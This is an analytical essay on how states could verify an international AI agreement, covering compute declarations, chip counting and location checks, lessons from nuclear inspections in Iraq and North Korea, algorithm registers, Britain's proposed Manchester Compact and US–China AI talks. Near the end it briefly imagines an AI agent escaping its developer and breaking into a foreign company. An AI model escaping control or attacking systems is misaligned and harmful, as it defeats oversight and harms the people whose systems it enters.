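Countries have to tolerate small differences between declared and estimated computing capacity. If China declared 100,000 H100e at a site and American analysts estimated 130,000 from its cooling equipment, the gap would be within the normal error of such estimates. An estimate of 250,000 would justify asking China about the gap.

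*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, confirming that declared computing was used as the state says and confirming that there is no undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres. The paper limits these checks to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes ordinary businesses and most universities.

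| What a state would declare | How others could check it | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and their legal entities | Company records, lists of chip users | National registers with different rules |
| Data centres and the number of chips in each | Satellite images, suppliers' records, inspectors | Public databases covering about half the world's AI computing |
| Training runs | Logs of what the chips did, repeated samples of the work | Confidential notifications to the EU |
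| Safety test results | Joint testing | Some joint tests by government institutes |

No government has to send any of this to a rival. The measures in the first two rows could start soon. Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Later, servers around the world could locate chips by sending them messages and timing the replies. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would need a secret key that its owner can't extract, or another machine could answer in its place.

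Counting chips doesn't show what they have been doing. For this, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a register of its work and show that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) remain for a prohibited training run. Take a site with 100,000 H100e over 90 days:

100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours

Suppose the operator can prove what the chips did for 200 million of those hours. Running at 40% of an H100's peak, they could have used the other 16 million for:

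16,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 2.3 × 10^25 operations

That is less than a quarter of 10^26, so this site could not have performed an undeclared run of that size alone. But five sites with the same gap could together have done 1.15 × 10^26 operations, so the accounts have to balance for the whole country.

Proving what the chips did during the 200 million hours is the difficult part. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need computers that both sides trusted not to leak the model. Scher and Thiergart say this would be hard to achieve. A cruder method is to make large training runs impractical at some sites by dividing the chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large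 model together.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of verifying an agreement, each of which could eventually work alone:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The three methods that depend on people need relatively little preparation. The technical methods need much more research, and until that is done, a determined state could probably get around them. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements, so a country could use a database like Epoch AI's to raise a question but not to settle it.

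### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Like other members without nuclear weapons, it had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors checked the declaration. They visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to count its reactor fuel. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they counted the highly enriched fuel and found none missing.

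Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. It mainly separated the uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as wasteful. Iraqi scientists did some of the research at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The main enrichment plants were at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, which Iraq had not declared.

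The inspectors had done what everyone then understood to be their job, confirming that declared material was where Iraq said it was. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to visit an undeclared site, and it had no intelligence service to tell it where to look. The American military had not done much better. It began the air war in January 1991 with two nuclear sites on its target list, and inspectors later found more than 20.

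After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 a team outside a military base near Fallujah photographed trucks driving away with the magnets as Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. It later emerged that Iraq had also planned to seize the reactor fuel between two inspections and make a single bomb from it. Even an accurate declaration of that fuel would have given the world only a few months' warning.

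### What the Additional Protocol changed

In a second case, better evidence helped inspectors challenge a country's declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA analysed samples and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times. American satellite images pointed to two undeclared sites that might hold waste from the separation. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

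The inspectors never saw the waste, but other governments learned a good deal from the refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal as a violation in itself, so that a state gains nothing by keeping inspectors out.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing one. It made two large changes. First, states have to declare much more than nuclear material:

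- every building on a nuclear site and its use
- uranium mines
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material
- factories that make certain equipment, such as centrifuge parts
- exports of specialised equipment
- plans for the next ten years

Second, inspectors can go to more places. They can ask to see any building on a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit other locations to resolve an inconsistency, normally after giving the state a chance to explain it. They can wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. The state can cover equipment to protect its secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

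With those rights, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have entered the other buildings. The undeclared plants would still have been hard to find, although reports on imported equipment might have revealed them. The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran applied it without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The lesson from Iraq applies well to AI. An inspector who checked only declared training runs could find a data centre's records in order while an undeclared run took place in the next building. An AI declaration should therefore follow the protocol and include data centres under construction, stored chips, chip exports and chip factories.

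Checking those exports should be easier than checking exports of nuclear equipment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between 1 and 3. He estimates that regulators could focus on 5 to 10 companies worldwide.

Belfield would reward cooperation with access to advanced chips. An international AI agency would certify each country's rules, and countries without a certificate could not import the chips. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states gave up nuclear weapons and got help with peaceful nuclear power. The import ban would put pressure on a country that depends on Nvidia, but China already trains models on Huawei's chips and has been under American export controls for years.

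The comparison with nuclear inspections is weakest on evidence. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip's past calculations leave no trace unless somebody saved a log. A finished model can also leave the country on a few storage drives, and counting the chips there would not reveal it. A bomb needs a certain amount of material, which the IAEA sets at about 8 kg of plutonium for its own planning, but the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, so negotiators would have to revise any limit on computing every year or two.

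The treaty also exempts the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 from full inspections. An AI agreement that exempted the leading countries would be pointless, because the developers that matter most are in the United States and China. A better model for these two countries may be New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. The two sides exchanged data on their missiles and bombers twice a year, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, though inspections stopped in 2020.

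### Company promises and government institutes

The nearest thing to an international list of frontier developers is the set of companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the most important Chinese developers, did not sign.

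The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. They agreed to say what level of risk would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below it. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published frameworks by December 2025, but none of the three Chinese signatories had.

The promise to publish a framework was easier to keep than the promise to hold back a model that is too risky. The Future of Life Institute found that four of the signatories have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause. The commitments have no inspectors or penalties, but outsiders had a public list of names and a deadline, so they could easily see who was late.

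Several governments also have institutes that test AI models. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU but not China, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested AI agents together and, in February 2026, published areas of agreement on how to run automated tests. Agreeing on methods helps with the last row of the table above, because governments can't exchange test results usefully if each one measures something different. But the network doesn't inspect anyone. CSIS also finds that international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

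### Registers that don't match

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, compares the readiness of 24 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, to govern frontier AI. Researchers from Beijing and Cambridge led the project. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax were among the contributors, so it is not independent of the industry.

To count as having relatively stable arrangements for registration, a country needed a public register of AI systems or algorithms and had to have inspected or audited some systems since 2024. Registration was one of the weaker areas. Only about a quarter of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. More than half had them for taking part in international bodies, but at most seven had them for warning other countries about risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

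Some registers list AI systems rather than developers, and two such registers can have very little in common. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) contrasts China's filing system with Britain's register. Filing is compulsory in China, and the extra requirements for large models include testing and blocking keywords. In Britain, public bodies describe the algorithms they use in a standard template, and no regulator has to approve them. Britain's register could show that a ministry uses a chatbot, but it would not include a lab that sells nothing to the government. Exchanging the two registers would give neither country a list of the other's developers.

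Governments would first have to agree on which developers to list. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold, while the EU and New York start with the amount of compute used. If an agreement let each country choose its own definition, a government could, without lying, omit a lab it didn't want to disclose.

### Passing on confidential reports

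Regulators already hold much of the most useful information but may not share it with anyone else. Narayan proposes a modest solution within the United States, where New York could share its confidential AI safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would require no new legislation, and it would suit DIGIT well because DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services.

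The other states would have to keep the reports as confidential as New York does. If one of them had a broader public records law, a journalist or competitor could use that law to request reports that New York had refused to release.

Financial regulators have faced the same problem. For years China refused to let American inspectors see the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because it said they might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove such companies from American stock exchanges if the refusals continued. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, inspectors examined papers in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the American audit regulator said it had received full access for the first time.

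The case shows that China can give American officials access to sensitive company records when the consequences of refusing are serious enough. An AI agreement would need comparable pressure, but the threat of delisting would not work on a private lab or one listed in Hong Kong.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails:

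- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would produce some of the information that a declaration system needs, but they cover what developers tell governments. The announcement doesn't cover what governments would tell one another, and it mentions no list of developers, data centres or training runs. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those could address this.

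The G20 is a promising place to try because it includes both the United States and China. By then, Burnham had talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned to talk to the head of OpenAI. A compact negotiated mainly with those three companies would be hard to present to China as a neutral standard. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help those that can't test a frontier model themselves.

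### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government has been wary of international oversight, and told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. It is more interested in tracking chips. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring features that verify a chip's location, to keep American chips out of rival countries. Such features could also support a mutual agreement, but China has little reason to trust a tool that the United States wants for enforcing export controls.

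China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups and interference with the supply chain, which would rule out something like Belfield's plan to withhold chips. But China supports new international institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. The chair's statement from a concurrent conference there called for early warning of risks and for "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", according to the World Internet Conference. Such mechanisms would require much less of a government than letting foreigners count its chips.

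The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described a meeting in September as their first AI dialogue, though officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit in Washington later in September, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. China's Foreign Ministry gave few details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The White House called the planned talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

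A channel for reporting incidents between countries could be quite useful for tracing an AI agent to its developer. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese company, Chinese officials could send the traces it left to a contact in Washington, who could ask American labs to search their logs. But this depends on each government choosing to respond.

### Secrets, military sites and unequal burdens

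Secrecy is a much stronger objection to inspections than to lists. A government could declare that a training run exceeded 10^26 operations without giving the exact figure, so a competitor could not work out how much data the developer used. Inspectors inside a data centre might learn how a lab connects its chips, and someone could use a device attached to those chips to steal the model. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet every device. They also worry that verification could concentrate power, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve before anyone uses such a device to stop a chip.

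Military programmes are harder to cover because governments will probably refuse to open them, and the World Internet Conference leaves them out of its comparison. But exempting them can defeat the purpose of the agreement. If each side could keep 50,000 H100e at exempt military sites, it could complete an undeclared run of 10^26 operations there about every two months. The line between military and commercial AI is also blurred, since the American military reportedly used Claude, a commercial model, in its war with Iran. A possible compromise is to declare how many chips the military has without saying where they are or what they do. Rivals could compare that figure with sales records, though smuggled or domestically made chips might be missing from both.

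Some governments may fear that a rival would use a list of data centres to choose targets. Listing the largest sites would add little to this risk, because anyone can already look up Abilene or Colossus 2, and a rival's satellites can find them. A declaration would reveal more about smaller sites, so governments could give exact addresses only to an inspectorate and exchange national totals with each other.

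In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites every January, even in years when their armies were fighting. The lists may be incomplete, but the exchange shows that two hostile countries can tell each other where sensitive sites are if they also promise not to attack them.

Countries with open records would carry a heavier burden. Anyone can check an American declaration against permits, court cases and securities filings, and a false one would probably end up in a newspaper. A false Chinese declaration would be much more likely to go undetected. China could complain that it would be revealing more, because outsiders already know less about its developers.

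The IAEA can reduce routine inspections in a country once it has concluded that all of the country's nuclear material is accounted for and in peaceful use. An AI inspectorate could likewise inspect countries less often if outsiders can check their declarations against public records, and more often if outsiders can't.
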